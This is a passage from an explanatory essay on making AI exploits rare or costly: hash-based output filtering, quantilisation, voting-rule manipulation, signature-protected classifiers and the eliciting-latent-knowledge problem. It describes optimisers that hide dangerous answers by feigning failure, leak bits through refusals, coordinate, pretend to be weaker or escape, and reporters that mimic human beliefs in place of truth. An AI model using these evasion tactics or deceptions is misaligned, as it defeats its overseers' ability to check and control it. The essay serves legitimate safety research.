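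Fischer's remedy is to compare the results of several different optimisers, or of modified versions of one. If one finds an answer where another returned nothing, the designer has reason to suspect the second and can scrap or retrain it. This stops working if all sufficiently capable optimisers follow the same strategy of returning nothing. Fischer also suggests asking for dangerous outputs, and then discarding them, to learn how large $D$ is, but an optimiser could hide those as well.

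Paul Christiano ran into this problem with an earlier scheme in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (paulfchristiano, 2010). He imagined questioning a series of imprisoned genies that hate humanity but want above all to avoid punishment. A filter reports only whether each genie has found a valid proof of some theorem. One binary search finds the length of the shortest proof, and another adds random constraints until only one or two proofs are left. About 80 questions are enough for a proof of length one trillion. Only the last genie sends an actual proof, and it has almost no choice about which one.

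But a genie can't prove that there is no solution. Commenters pointed out that it could pretend to have failed, which would let it send bits of its choice, and that the genies might coordinate their refusals. Christiano later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". Fischer's method is less vulnerable to this if the designer can set $m$ without the optimiser's help and stops at the first refusal. Even so, the optimiser can convey one bit per request by either answering or refusing. A commenter on Fischer's post wondered whether an AI could conquer the world with a kilobyte sent this way, which would take about 8,000 requests. Fischer agreed that this was a concern, and thought it could be worse if the optimiser tricked people into asking more questions or lowering $m$ too far.

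### A weaker version for a limited optimiser

If $m$ is large enough to remove every dangerous answer, even an all-powerful optimiser can't return one. Fischer suggests for a weaker optimiser, it might be enough to make the dangerous answers too hard to find. That allows a smaller $m$, which also makes the honest task easier.

Suppose there are $2^{100}$ possible outputs and difficulty is measured by rarity. With $2^{60}$ acceptable answers and $2^{20}$ dangerous ones, finding an acceptable answer takes 40 bits of optimisation and finding a dangerous one takes 80. An optimiser capable of 85 bits can find both. A hash test with $m=2^{10}$ raises the requirements to 50 and 90 bits, so the optimiser can no longer find a dangerous answer, even though about a thousand of them still pass.

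This assumes that, as $m$ grows, the difficulty of finding an answer in $S\cap R$ rises no faster than the difficulty of finding one in $D\cap R$. The assumption holds in the example because the hash adds $\log_2 m$ bits to both. Fischer gives this logarithmic case as an illustration and hasn't explored the assumption in detail.

In a real search, the hash test may not add the same difficulty to honest solutions and exploits. Suppose an exploit has some free bits, such as the wording of a comment, while every bit of an honest solution matters. Once the optimiser has found one exploit, it can vary the comment until it passes the hash test. To pass honestly, it may have to find one complete solution after another. If an honest solution takes $2^{30}$ steps to find and an exploit takes $2^{40}$, a hash test with $m=2^{20}$ raises the honest solution to about $2^{50}$ steps but leaves the exploit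 at about $2^{40}$, making the exploit easier to find.

Even without such a loophole, the constraint can make the problem harder to solve. Meel and Akshay (2020), in *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting*, note that long parity checks slow down modern SAT solvers, and that the standard construction puts half of all variables into each check on average. They developed hash functions with shorter checks that run faster and still come with strong guarantees. One commenter on Fischer's post worried that developers would probably want to train the weakest system that can do the task, and that extra constraints might force them to train a stronger one. Fischer replied that finding the weakest adequate system could be hard, especially if systems pretend to be weaker than they are.

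### Quantilisation

Fischer's method is closely related to *quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016) while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution $\gamma$, such as a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. At $q=1$ it imitates the distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

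A quantiliser chooses any given action $a$ with probability $Q(a)\le\gamma(a)/q$, because the actions in the top fraction only have their probabilities scaled up by $1/q$. If $c(a)$ is a cost that is never negative and that the designer may not know how to measure, it follows that

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\le\frac{1}{q}\sum_a\gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

Picking from the top 10% therefore causes, on average, at most 10 times as much harm as picking from the whole trusted distribution, and picking from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much. If one human action in a million causes a disaster, a quantiliser that uses the top 1% causes one at most once in 10,000 actions. Taylor also proved that no other strategy gives a better guarantee when the designer knows only that the trusted distribution's average harm is below some limit.

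*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. It also asks where trusted distributions would come from, and warns that people could keep selecting more strictly for better results until the system suddenly fails. If nearly all the highest-scoring actions are exploits, a small enough $q$ leaves almost nothing else to choose from.

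The hash method approximates a quantiliser when $m$ is close to $|S|$. About one acceptable output then passes, so the optimiser has little choice, and its answer is close to a uniform random sample from $S$. The trusted distribution here is uniform over all outputs, and $q=|S|/|O|$, where $O$ is the set of possible outputs. In the example with $2^{100}$ outputs, $q$ is $2^{-40}$. A random output is dangerous with probability $2^{-80}$, so the quantiliser bound on the risk is $2^{-40}$, the same as the union bound at $m=|S|$. Fischer handles other distributions by weighting the outputs. The drawback of such a large $m$ is that often no acceptable output passes.

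A quantiliser has to follow its sampling procedure faithfully, whereas the hash test imposes randomness from outside on a system that may not cooperate. Fischer notes that if the optimiser is trustworthy and only the objective is flawed, a much simpler fix is to give every good-enough output the same score and add some noise.

Experiments support using quantilisation to avoid exploits, but give weaker support for using it to improve on human behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested it in a small grid world with up to four goal tiles worth 0.9 each and one corrupt tile that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. An ordinary learning agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. A quantilising agent collected a similar displayed reward but a much higher true reward.

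Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations. In one task, a hopping robot earned its proxy reward by leaning forward, and a maximiser leaned over and fell. Quantilisers achieved a higher true reward than the maximiser in all three tasks. They did substantially better than plain imitation of the demonstrations only with the hopping robot, at $q=0.01$, and somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Carey also showed that the guarantee disappears if the part of the true reward missing from the proxy has no upper or lower limit.

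*Explained Simply Quantilizers* mentions a simpler approximation, which is to sample $N$ actions and keep the best. An action can be chosen only if it is sampled, so its probability rises by a factor of at most $N$. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that true reward can rise and then fall as this kind of selection gets stricter.

### Are dangerous answers rare?

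The writer Gwern, commenting on Fischer's post, argues that the method assumes the wrong threat. Insecure systems are far more common than secure ones, because security takes work and a single omission can undo it. Gwern gives an example that requires no plotting by the optimiser. Someone asks it for a plan to cure cancer and checks dozens of versions without finding anything suspicious. But every version stores its backups in a MongoDB database, and nobody sets a proper password. Outsiders copy the optimiser's files within hours, and thousands of people are soon running it without safeguards.

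Fischer accepted the distinction between deliberate harm and harm by omission, but thought removing deliberate harm was still extremely useful. Developers would then only need to protect against accidents and human attackers, which should be easier than protecting against a superintelligence. In this case, it would be enough to keep the optimiser's computer off the internet and carry out the plan on another machine. Gwern replied that people have connected language models to the internet anyway. Fischer agreed that the method doesn't solve that problem, but suggested it could still help a developer with enough of a lead to be careful.

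Gwern also argued that when harmless-looking choices are so often unsafe, even one bit of malicious choice can do a lot of damage. An optimiser could pick MongoDB over PostgreSQL, which has safer defaults, and so bring the chance of a leak close to 100%. Another commenter objected that this example lets the optimiser choose an important bit to control. If two answers pass the hash test, the optimiser can only choose between two random strings or stay silent. Fischer agreed and said that measuring optimisation in bits is subtler than it looks.

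If half of all acceptable plans use the leaky database, a random choice leaks half the time. With two surviving plans, the optimiser can find a leaky one about 75% of the time, and with seven, about 99%. With a million, as in the example with $m=2^{40}$, it would almost certainly find one. So one bit of choice doesn't have the effect Gwern describes, but a few bits do. The optimiser can also return nothing, which gives it another try whenever the designer draws a new hash function. Even if only one plan survived, it would leak half the time, because the hash removes safe and leaky plans at the same rate.

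Fischer concedes that the method suits a goal only if most acceptable answers achieve it without side effects such as the optimiser escaping, and that asking for $10^{30}$ paperclips would go badly. Christiano similarly warned in 2010 that almost all cancer cures might also wipe out humanity. Another commenter doubts that dangerous answers are rare for any project ambitious enough to change the world's course, since most of these projects involve technology that could be used to take over.

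The method looks more promising for narrower tasks. Fischer thinks it could be used to safely obtain a formally verified proof of a mathematical theorem. It might also help with writing a compiler, because an intricate backdoor that relies on several obscure bugs should be very rare among valid compilers. An ordinary careless security hole is much more common, and the hash test would not make it rarer.

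## Voting rules and classifiers built to be hard to exploit

A hash test removes dangerous outputs at random, while cryptography leaves them in place but makes them too hard to find. For example, the key to an encrypted file always exists, but finding it would take an attacker impractically long. Researchers have tried to protect voting rules and image classifiers in the same way. Theorems in both fields guarantee that exploits exist under broad conditions, so protection has to come from making them hard to find.

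### Strategic voting

In an election, the voting rule is the specification, and the designer wants each voter to submit their true order of preference. A voter who submits a different order to get a result they like better is engaging in manipulation, or strategic voting. Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010), in *AI's War on Manipulation*, give an example with 209 voters and three candidates, B, L and U. They use the Borda count, in which each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. The true preferences are L > B > U for 104 voters, B > L > U for 98, and U > B > L for the other seven.

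If everyone votes honestly, B wins with 307 points to L's 306, and U gets 14. But if one supporter of L moves B to last place, B loses a point and ties with L. If two supporters do this, L wins. If all 104 of L's supporters rank B last and all 98 of B's supporters rank L last, U wins with 216 points to L's 208 and B's 203, even though 202 of the 209 voters like U least.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that under any voting rule with three or more candidates, a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, unless one voter dictates the result or some candidate can never win.

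Voters who know their own preferences need no computation to vote honestly, so manipulation is almost always harder than honesty. That difference doesn't protect the election, because a successful manipulation gets the voter a better result, so manipulation would have to be hard in absolute terms.

### Rules that are NP-hard to manipulate

John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed this kind of protection in 1989. They wanted a voting rule under which the winner is quick to compute but a successful manipulation is NP-hard to compute, even for a voter who knows all the other ballots.

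NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Manipulation is in NP if the winner is easy to compute, because recounting the votes with a given ballot included shows whether that ballot works. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP, including many scheduling, routing and packing problems for which nobody has published such a method. To prove that a voting rule is NP-hard to manipulate, researchers translate each instance of a known NP-hard problem into an election that a voter can manipulate exactly when the original instance has a solution.

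Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick first obtained a discouraging result: for Borda and many other voting rules, a simple procedure finds a manipulation whenever one exists. The voter puts their preferred candidate first, then fills each lower place with any remaining candidate who can go there without overtaking the preferred one. If no remaining candidate fits, no ballot can make the preferred candidate win. Putting the preferred candidate first fixes that candidate's score, and each later placement fixes another candidate's score, so the voter never has to revise an earlier placement.

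In the example, a supporter of L who ranks L first brings L to 306 points. B already has 306 points from the other voters, so ranking B second would put B ahead of L. Ranking U second brings U to only 15 points, so the supporter ranks U second and B last. With 20 candidates, there are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible ballots, but this procedure tests at most 190 placements.

The three then found a rule, second-order Copeland, that is NP-hard to manipulate. Copeland's rule gives a candidate one point for each rival they beat in a head-to-head majority vote and half a point for each tie, and the second-order version adds an elaborate way of breaking ties. In 1991, Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the same for single transferable vote (STV), which Australia uses to elect its House of Representatives. Each voter ranks the candidates. As long as nobody has a majority of first places, the candidate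 with the fewest drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots passes to the next remaining candidate on it.

Suppose eight people have voted in an STV election. Two ranked the candidates X > Y > Z, two ranked them Y > Z > X, and four ranked them Z > X > Y. A ninth voter, whose true preference is X > Y > Z, can submit any one of six possible rankings.

| Ninth voter's ballot | First places for X, Y, Z | Next step | Winner |
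|---|---|---|---|
| X > Y > Z (honest) or X > Z > Y | 3, 2, 4 | Y drops out and Z gains 2 votes | Z |
| Y > X > Z or Y > Z > X | 2, 3, 4 | X drops out and Y gains 2 votes | Y |
| Z > X > Y or Z > Y > X | 2, 2, 5 | none, since Z has a majority | Z |

If the voter ranks the candidates honestly, their least favourite wins, but if they put Y first, their second choice wins. Putting Y first changes who drops out, and therefore where other people's votes go. With many candidates, a manipulator may have to consider a huge number of possible elimination orders, and filling in the ballot from the top no longer determines what happens to each candidate.

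With three candidates, however, the voter can try all six ballots. Ten candidates allow about 3.6 million ballots, which a computer can still try one by one. NP-hardness applies only when the number of candidates can grow without limit.

A coalition has more options, but not many more when there are few candidates. If ten manipulators face three candidates, only the number who submit each of the six possible ballots matters, and there are 3,003 ways to divide them up. Counting ballots this way isn't enough if votes have different weights, as at a shareholders' meeting, because it then matters who submits which ballot. For most rules studied, weighted manipulation by a coalition is NP-hard with as few as three or four candidates. Faliszewski and Procaccia also list several rules that, with unweighted votes, are easy for a lone voter to manipulate but NP-hard for a coalition of two.

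### Typical elections turned out to be easy

NP-hardness is only worst-case hardness, so typical instances may still be easy. Faliszewski and Procaccia illustrate this with the partition problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly half the total. The problem is NP-hard, but a program can solve it for 100 whole numbers, none above 1,000, by keeping a table of the totals it can reach so far. This takes about five million updates, compared with checking $2^{100}$ subsets. The hard lists contain enormous numbers. Likewise, the elections in NP-hardness proofs may look nothing like real ones.

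Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, argued that no reasonable voting rule is usually hard to manipulate. They proved that manipulation is easy in elections with two properties. First, the manipulators can make either of exactly two candidates win. Second, if they can elect a candidate, ranking that candidate first and a rival last never leaves the rival as the winner. The manipulators can then try any set of ballots and see who wins. Next, they try ranking each other candidate first in turn, with the original winner last. With ten candidates, this takes at most ten counts. In simulations, a large fraction of manipulable elections under common rules had both properties, but Faliszewski and Procaccia note that these simulations covered only certain distributions of votes and small numbers of candidates.

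Other results narrowed down where hard elections could be. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein showed that, under Borda and similar rules and fairly general assumptions, a coalition much larger than the square root of the number of other voters almost always succeeds with a trivial strategy, while a much smaller one can almost never succeed. Lirong Xia and Conitzer extended this to a large class of rules that includes STV. With a million voters, the uncertain cases are therefore coalitions of very roughly a thousand. For Borda, Procaccia, Rosenschein and Michael Zuckerman showed that if $k$ manipulators can elect a candidate, a simple procedure can do it with at most $k+1$.

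Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, tested STV because it appeared to be one of the hardest rules to manipulate. For each election, a search program either found a ballot that let a single voter manipulate the result or proved that none existed. Some of the other voters' ballots came from a uniform random distribution and some from real elections. Almost every election was easy for the program to settle, although the published worst-case bound for the search method is $1.62^m$ with $m$ candidates, or about $10^{21}$ for 100 candidates.

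Walsh's *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* (2010), which also covers the veto rule, tests many millions of elections, some drawn from models in which voters have similar preferences. Many NP-hard problems have a critical point where random instances suddenly become hard, but Walsh often found no such point in these elections. *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009) conjectures that STV is computationally easy for one voter to manipulate with at most a hundred voters and a hundred candidates. With more voters, one person usually can't change the result anyway.

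Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, proved a result that doesn't depend on a particular rule. They assume three candidates and voters who choose their true preferences uniformly at random. Let $M_i$ be the probability that voter $i$ benefits from replacing their true ballot with a random one. If the rule treats all candidates alike, then

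$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i \ge C'\epsilon^2,$$

where $C'$ is a positive constant, $n$ is the number of voters, and $\epsilon$ measures how far the rule is from a dictatorship and from electing only two of the candidates. A randomly chosen voter with a random ballot therefore succeeds with probability at least $C'\epsilon^2/n$.

Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Elchanan Mossel extended this to $m\ge4$ candidates, using a random change to four neighbouring places on the ballot. Their lower bound is $\epsilon^2/(10^9n^4m^{34})$. In complexity theory this counts as non-negligible, because it shrinks only polynomially as the election grows. But with ten voters and four candidates, it is less than one in $10^{33}$. The true probability may be far higher, but that doesn't follow from the theorem. Like the NP-hardness proofs, the theorem is about growth and is little help in judging elections of ordinary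 size. Walsh's experiments are therefore better evidence that the barrier fails in practice.

### The case for the defence

In *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008) defend the study of worst-case hardness, arguing that results on how often manipulation is easy have "debilitating limitations". Some of these results apply only to specific distributions of votes, and others depend on unproven assumptions or on definitions of "tractable" so loose that they include problems no program can solve. The results also don't show that manipulation takes polynomial time on average. The researchers add that worst-case hardness has to come first, since there is no point in asking how often a problem is hard if a fast method always solves it. They are right, but this shows only that worst-case hardness is necessary for a rule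 to resist manipulation, not that it is sufficient.

Friedgut and colleagues also see some room for the computational approach, because real votes are not uniformly random, the extension to four or more candidates requires a rule that treats all candidates alike, and only a few voters may be able to find a manipulation efficiently. In 2010, Faliszewski and Procaccia still considered the matter unsettled, partly because real preferences have structure. But structure can also help manipulators. Faliszewski and Procaccia cite research which found that some electorates in which everyone judges candidates by a single issue, such as the level of taxation, are more open to manipulation.

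A better argument for the defence is that a manipulator may not know how others voted. Researchers usually assume that manipulators know every other ballot, because a problem that is hard with full information should be at least as hard without it. But the same assumption weakens results showing that manipulation is easy, since a voter who doesn't know the other ballots may be unable to manipulate an election that Walsh's program would solve at once. In that case, however, the protection comes mainly from the secrecy of the ballot.

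Voting rules also lack one of cryptography's advantages. A cryptographer draws a key at random from a distribution chosen so that, as far as anyone knows, breaking the key is hard on average. The designer of a voting rule has to accept whatever ballots people submit, even if those ballots make manipulation easy.

### Small changes that fool a classifier

An image classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy with changes too small for people to notice. Researchers call such an input an *adversarial example*. One way to protect a classifier is to ensure that no harmful change exists within a given limit. A weaker aim is *computational robustness*, which allows such changes to exist as long as no polynomial-time attacker can find them.

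Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, proved that even the weaker aim cannot be achieved in some settings. Their theorem covers inputs made of $n$ statistically independent parts (a *product distribution*) and measures a change by the number of parts altered. If the classifier is wrong on any constant fraction of inputs, a polynomial-time attacker can get almost every input misclassified by changing only about $\sqrt n$ parts. The attacker needs only random inputs and the ability to query the classifier and the true labels, not access to the classifier's internals.

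Coin tosses show where the square root comes from. If each input is 10,000 fair tosses, the number of heads is usually within about 100 of 5,000. A classifier that is wrong whenever there are at least 5,100 heads errs about 2% of the time, but an attacker who starts with 5,000 heads needs to turn over only 100 coins, or 1% of the input. With a million coins and the same error rate, the attacker needs to turn over about 1,000, or 0.1%.

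The theorem covers errors with much less obvious patterns than this one. Earlier work had shown that almost every input is close to a misclassified one, a consequence of concentration of measure. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed how to find a nearby misclassified input efficiently. Roughly, their attack goes through the input's parts in order, uses random samples to estimate how each possible value affects the chance of an error, and changes a part only where doing so raises that chance enough.

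They also proved that an attacker can corrupt training data in a similar way. By replacing about $\sqrt m$ of $m$ training examples with other correctly labelled ones, a polynomial-time attacker can raise the average error on a chosen input from any constant level to nearly 100%. Checking that every label is correct would not reveal the attack. The result holds for any distribution of examples, even if the parts of each input are not independent.

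The theorem about altered inputs does need that independence, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. It also measures an attack by how many pixels change, not by how much each one changes, whereas many attacks on images change a lot of pixels slightly. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out using computational hardness to protect an image classifier.

### Classifiers that check signatures

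Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody later showed in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) that hardness can sometimes protect a classifier. They use digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Forging a signature on a new message without the secret key should be infeasible.

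The construction starts with any classifier $h$, even one that is easy to attack. Each honest input $x$ now comes with a short signature $\sigma$ and the public key $vk$ for checking it. The new classifier is

$$h'(x,\sigma,[vk])=\begin{cases}h(x) & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } x \text{ under } vk\\ \star & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The star means the classifier has detected tampering, so the attack fails. The brackets around $vk$ stand for an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so the classifier can recover the key even if many bits are wrong.

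Each input has its own newly generated pair of keys. With a single pair for all inputs, the learner would need the public key as well as its training examples, and only someone with the secret key could generate more examples. But with separate keys, an attacker could try to alter $x$, sign the result with their own key, and replace the public key in the input with theirs. The error-correcting code prevents this because the attacker would have to change a constant fraction of the encoded bits to make the classifier read a different key.

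Suppose an attacker can make $h$ fail by changing 10 bits of $x$, the signature has 300 bits, and the classifier can recover the key from up to 10,000 wrong bits. An attacker with unlimited computing power needs at most 310 changes, 10 in $x$ and up to 300 to replace the signature with a valid one found by trying every possibility. A polynomial-time attacker who may change up to 10,000 bits can't replace the key and has only a negligible chance of forging a signature, so the classifier's failure rate is at most negligibly higher than that of $h$ on honest inputs. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, because a signature depends on the message it signs, so the parts of the input are not independent.

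The construction gives the defender the advantage that voting rules lack, because whatever $x$ is, the attacker has to forge a signature for a key drawn at random. But it requires every honest input to arrive already signed, from a source that had the input before any attacker did and that keeps the secret key safe or destroys it. Ordinary photographs aren't signed this way. Even a camera that signs its own pictures would sign a picture of a traffic sign that someone had altered with a sticker. The signature prevents later changes to $x$, but it doesn't make $h$ any better at classifying it.

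The guarantee also applies only to small changes to an honest input. Anyone can generate a new pair of keys, so an attacker who can choose the whole input can pick an $x$ that $h$ gets wrong, sign it and submit it. A program that exploits a task's specification usually controls the whole input, because it writes its answer from scratch.

Some systems, such as a car reading a traffic sign, can't refuse to classify a suspicious input. Garg and colleagues therefore built another task, in which an input labelled 1 carries many copies of a valid signature and an input labelled 0 carries many copies of an invalid one. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker would have to spoil every copy to turn a 1 into a 0, which takes too many changes. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires forging a signature, which an attacker with unlimited computing power can do, making the classifier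 wrong half the time. The task is artificial, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect classifiers on natural tasks such as recognising images.

They also proved a converse. Suppose polynomial-time attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones against some learning method, on a task whose inputs are easy to generate and compare. Then one can quickly generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution, but no polynomial-time program finds a solution more than a negligible fraction of the time. Nobody has proved that this kind of hardness, called average-case hardness in NP, exists, so this kind of protection depends on an unproven assumption.

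### When hardness blocks the defender

Computational hardness can also stop the designer from finding a robust classifier. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) suggested this in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* as one explanation for why existing defences were weak. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the best defence at the time was less than 50% accurate under very small changes to the images, while ordinary classifiers were more than 95% accurate on unaltered images.

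To show that this is possible in principle, they constructed a task with two classes. A learner can efficiently find a simple linear rule that separates the classes, but small changes to the input can fool that rule. A robust classifier also exists, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it. But a learner restricted to *statistical queries*, which return only averages over the data, each correct to within a given precision, needs exponentially many queries to find it. Most common training methods are restricted in this way, including the stochastic gradient descent used to train neural networks.

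The task hides the useful information in a few randomly chosen directions of a high-dimensional space. Along these directions, the two classes follow well-separated patterns, but both patterns match a bell curve on many statistical averages. The data look like ordinary noise in every other direction, so averages reveal almost nothing about which directions are useful. Even exponentially precise estimates of these averages don't help enough. Bubeck and colleagues couldn't rule out a fast method that doesn't rely on averages, but they thought one unlikely.

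A specification that tests only accuracy on unaltered inputs accepts the linear rule, even though the designer wanted a robust classifier. The linear rule is easy to learn, while a robust classifier is exponentially hard to learn, at least for this kind of learner. Garg and colleagues show that signatures can partly offset this difficulty. They start with a similar task, for which no polynomial-time learner can find a classifier that resists attackers with unlimited computing power. After they add signatures, polynomial-time learners still can't find such a classifier, but there is one that resists polynomial-time attackers.

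### How safe the assumptions are

Digital signatures depend on *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that these functions exist, so cryptographers rely on particular schemes that have withstood years of attempts to break them. AI models are now finding attacks that people had missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers.

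On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. According to the companies, they do not immediately threaten the public or affect the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

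The companies did not name the affected algorithms or say how much computation an attack would take. They are also withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. It is therefore unclear from the announcement whether any signature scheme is affected, or whether anyone could carry out an attack in practice. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. Three days before the announcement, US agencies had also called for faster upgrades. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agencies also said recent AI advances did not pose an immediate and widespread threat to current cryptography.

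The joint statement distinguishes these weaknesses from a theoretical quantum attack that Anthropic published on 30 November. The attack targets the mathematics of lattices, on which two of the NIST standards depend. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), it would require a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* explains that the attack beats earlier methods only for keys far larger than those in use, and is much slower at practical sizes.

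An attack that is faster only for enormous keys does not threaten ordinary keys, just as NP-hardness does not protect small elections. But it does matter for predictions about larger keys. Cryptographers who reviewed the attack concluded that scaling up the standards in a certain way would increase their security against quantum computers much more slowly than previously believed. They also expected improvements to the attack soon.

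A designer who relies on cryptography knows, at best, how difficult the fastest published attack is. The scheme can be easier to break than that, and someone may already know a faster attack, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do for some algorithms. If the protection is meant to restrain a very capable AI system, that system might find a faster attack itself.

The reviewers recommend combining schemes based on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace. This advice could be applied to the construction by Garg and colleagues by requiring two signatures on each input, one from each scheme, so an attacker would have to forge both. If one scheme failed, the other would still protect existing inputs. If both failed, someone would have to check all those inputs for tampering and then sign them again.

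## Making honest answers cheaper than predicting what people will believe

Cryptography tries to make exploits infeasible. When developers train an AI system, it may be enough for the exploit to require a larger or slower program than the intended solution, because training can favour the smaller or faster of two programs that do equally well on the training examples. Researchers have explored this idea for systems that answer questions. If people grade answers by what they believe, an honest program and one that predicts their beliefs both get full marks on every question people judge correctly, and their answers differ only when people are wrong.

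### The diamond and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its *predictor* takes camera footage and a possible plan and predicts what the camera will show next. The system runs many plans through the predictor and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. That plan might stop a thief, but it might also swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera keep showing the diamond after a thief has taken it.

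A predictor that correctly forecasts such footage must account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. Its information about the tampering is knowledge in that limited sense, and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a system to report such information. Developers could train a *reporter*, a second program that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train it on situations simple enough for people to label with confidence, and hope that it also answers honestly about situations nobody can follow.

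Two different reporters match all those labels. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's internal information into human terms. The *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the plan and the footage. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. The labels are the specification, the direct translator is the intended solution, and the human simulator is the exploit.

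Christiano and colleagues compare the two by assuming that the predictor and the person each reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Inference means working out the likely values of unseen variables from the observed ones. If the predictor's net has a variable for what occupies each point in space, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond and converts its position into "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The human simulator takes only the plan and the footage from the predictor and runs inference in a copy of the person's net.

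Better labels help only up to a point. The person who operated the vault could supply them, since they know about tricks an observer would miss, and AI assistants could help people understand more. But a reporter can simulate these better-informed people too, and some tampering may rely on physics that even they don't understand. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator. If a million labels include 100 mistakes that it reproduces, it matches 100 more labels than a direct translator that gets every answer right. Christiano and colleagues mostly set mistakes aside, because training could produce either reporter even when every label is correct.

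### Five penalties

A designer can penalise a reporter in training for its size or some other feature. If an honest reporter and a human simulator match the labels equally well, training should then select the one with the lower penalty. Christiano and colleagues test each penalty by looking for a possible situation in which the human simulator gets the lower penalty. Such a counterexample shows that the penalty isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would usually fail.

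*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* first compares the two reporters by size. The human simulator has to contain a person's entire model of the world, while the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. Developers could also train a separate reporter for a single question, which would shrink the direct translator much more than the human simulator. But the human simulator stays the same size as the predictor grows, while the direct translator may grow with it. If the human simulator takes a million bits and the direct translator takes 1% as many bits as the predictor, the direct translator is smaller only until the predictor reaches 100 million bits.

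One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells in each object, so it grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator stores only how the objects behave, so it grows more slowly. With large enough objects, the human simulator becomes the smaller program. It also becomes faster, because the direct translator has to check every cell in a pattern.

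A penalty on computation time therefore has a similar weakness but a better chance of working. The human simulator has to run inference in the person's net to answer even one question, and inference can be very slow. The predictor has already done its inference to forecast the footage, and the direct translator can reuse the results. Suppose there are 100 ways to hack the camera and the operator uses the ninth. The human simulator may have to check all 100 to reach the operator's label, while the direct translator can look up the answer. As AI systems handle harder situations, this saving could grow along with the computation that translation requires.

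Whether the human simulator's computation grows fast enough depends on the training questions. If inference in the person's net is easy on all of them, that computation stays fixed, and direct translation becomes slower than simulation once the predictor is large enough. Harder questions don't necessarily help. The human simulator couldn't read an encrypted message, but the predictor probably couldn't either, so the direct translator would gain no advantage. The designer needs questions that the predictor has already solved, that people can label correctly, and that the human simulator can't answer by some faster shortcut. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out such a set of questions. They would also accept a weaker result, in which the fastest reporter uses direct translation as one of its steps, because developers might be able to extract that step.

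Another penalty depends on where in the predictor's computation a reporter reads. It counts the reporter's own computation plus all the computation behind whatever it reads. The human simulator needs the footage, which the predictor produces last, whereas the direct translator can stop once the predictor has settled where the diamond is. Suppose a thief takes the diamond at minute 10 behind a fake screen, which tears at minute 50. The direct translator can answer after the predictor has simulated 10 minutes, but the human simulator also needs the later footage, because it might reveal the theft.

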